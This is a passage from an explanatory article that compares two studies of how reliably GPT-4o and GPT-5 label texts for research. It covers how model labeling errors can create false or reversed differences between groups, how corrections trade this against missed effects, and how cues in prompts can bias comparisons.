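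Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because random errors affect both groups alike. GPT-4o produced false differences more than three times as often, which suggests that its errors, like ChatGPT's in the refugee interviews, depended on the group. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword, such as "Trump", and the keyword itself could have caused some of the labeling errors.

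Accurate labels didn't prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% even though the labels had an F1 score of 0.93. When GPT-4o's labels did lead to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was still off by an average of 40%.

A dishonest researcher could get wrong results much more often by trying several models and prompts and reporting whichever combination gave the desired result. At least one combination showed a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and at least one reversed the direction for 68.3% of those where a real difference did exist. High figures are expected with at least 90 combinations per hypothesis. They measure the danger of choosing a prompt after seeing the results, not the error rate of a prompt chosen in advance.

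The 31% may overstate how often GPT-4o would mislead a careful researcher. The human labels are a limited sample, and a small change can move a result across the threshold. Errors were most common for results close to it. But Baumann and colleagues found many errors far from the threshold too, and their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They had also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models.

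When the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found a false difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real one existed. With 100 human labels alone, the share was about 10%. Corrections such as that of Egami and colleagues also reduced false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. They miss more because their confidence intervals are wider. In the platform example, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 6 points with 200 trusted labels per group, so the platform would usually miss a real difference of 5 points. The uncorrected gap seems more precise only because its confidence interval doesn't account for the model's errors.

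On average, 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than any method that included model labels. Egami and colleagues, however, found that adding model labels made estimates slightly more accurate. The first study measured success by significance decisions and the second by the size of the error, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Evidence that model labels are close to human ones

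Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) are far more optimistic in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*. They tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, on more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks from over 300 public datasets, with up to 200 texts per task. For the best models, median accuracy was 85%, and the middle half of the tasks ranged from about 70% to 95%. Another 23 measures had several human raters per item. GPT-5 agreed with the human consensus more closely than a typical rater did on 13 of these, less closely on 3 and about equally on 7.

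The wording of the prompt made little difference to the ratings. The researchers rated 300 passages from State of the Union addresses on ten attributes, such as populism, using 100 versions of the prompt, including one of 32 words and one in mock Shakespearean English. The average correlation with the ratings from the standard prompt ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across the attributes.

They also tested whether the model assigns a label based on a speaker's general politics. They generated 1,000 speeches by fictional Labour politicians, with and without a paragraph supporting environmental protection. Removing the paragraph lowered the average "pro-environment" rating from 93.5 to 2.2 out of 100, although the speeches remained just as left-wing. This is good evidence that the model doesn't assign a position on an issue the text doesn't mention. But the test contains only clear cases, and context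 usually has more influence on borderline ones.

OpenAI funded the research. One of the three authors works there, and another worked there during the research. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Whether the two studies conflict

They largely agree on prompt style. Baumann and colleagues found that adding examples or detail to the prompt explained almost none of the variation in risk after accounting for accuracy and other factors. But a change that has little effect on average can still move a particular result across the significance threshold.

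Neither study tested the effect of a belief stated in the prompt, such as a reviewer's verdict on the item. Asirvatham and colleagues warn that a prompt written to favour one group of texts will bias the results.

Their measure of stability could also miss such a bias. Suppose that ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, and that a cue adds 10 points to every passage by one party's presidents, who gave half of the addresses. If the parties' ratings were otherwise alike, the new ratings would still correlate at 0.98 with the old ones, even though the cue had created a false gap of 10 points between the parties.

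Accuracy has the same limitation. In the platform example, 87% of the labels in the second group are correct, slightly above the accuracy for the median task in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, but the measured rate for that group is still 11 points too high. Asirvatham and colleagues show that a current model will probably label most texts as people would, but Baumann and colleagues show that this isn't enough to trust a comparison between groups.

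The main disagreement is about how often a good model's remaining errors change a finding. The newest OpenAI model that Baumann and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and GPT-5 was more accurate in tests by Asirvatham and colleagues, so the risk may now be lower than 31%. Rerunning the 2,361 hypotheses with a newer model would show by how much. It wouldn't show the effect of a cue, because the prompts in that study were not designed to contain one. To measure that effect, a researcher has to compare the groups in their own study twice, once with blind labels and once with informed ones, and check whether the gap between the groups changes.
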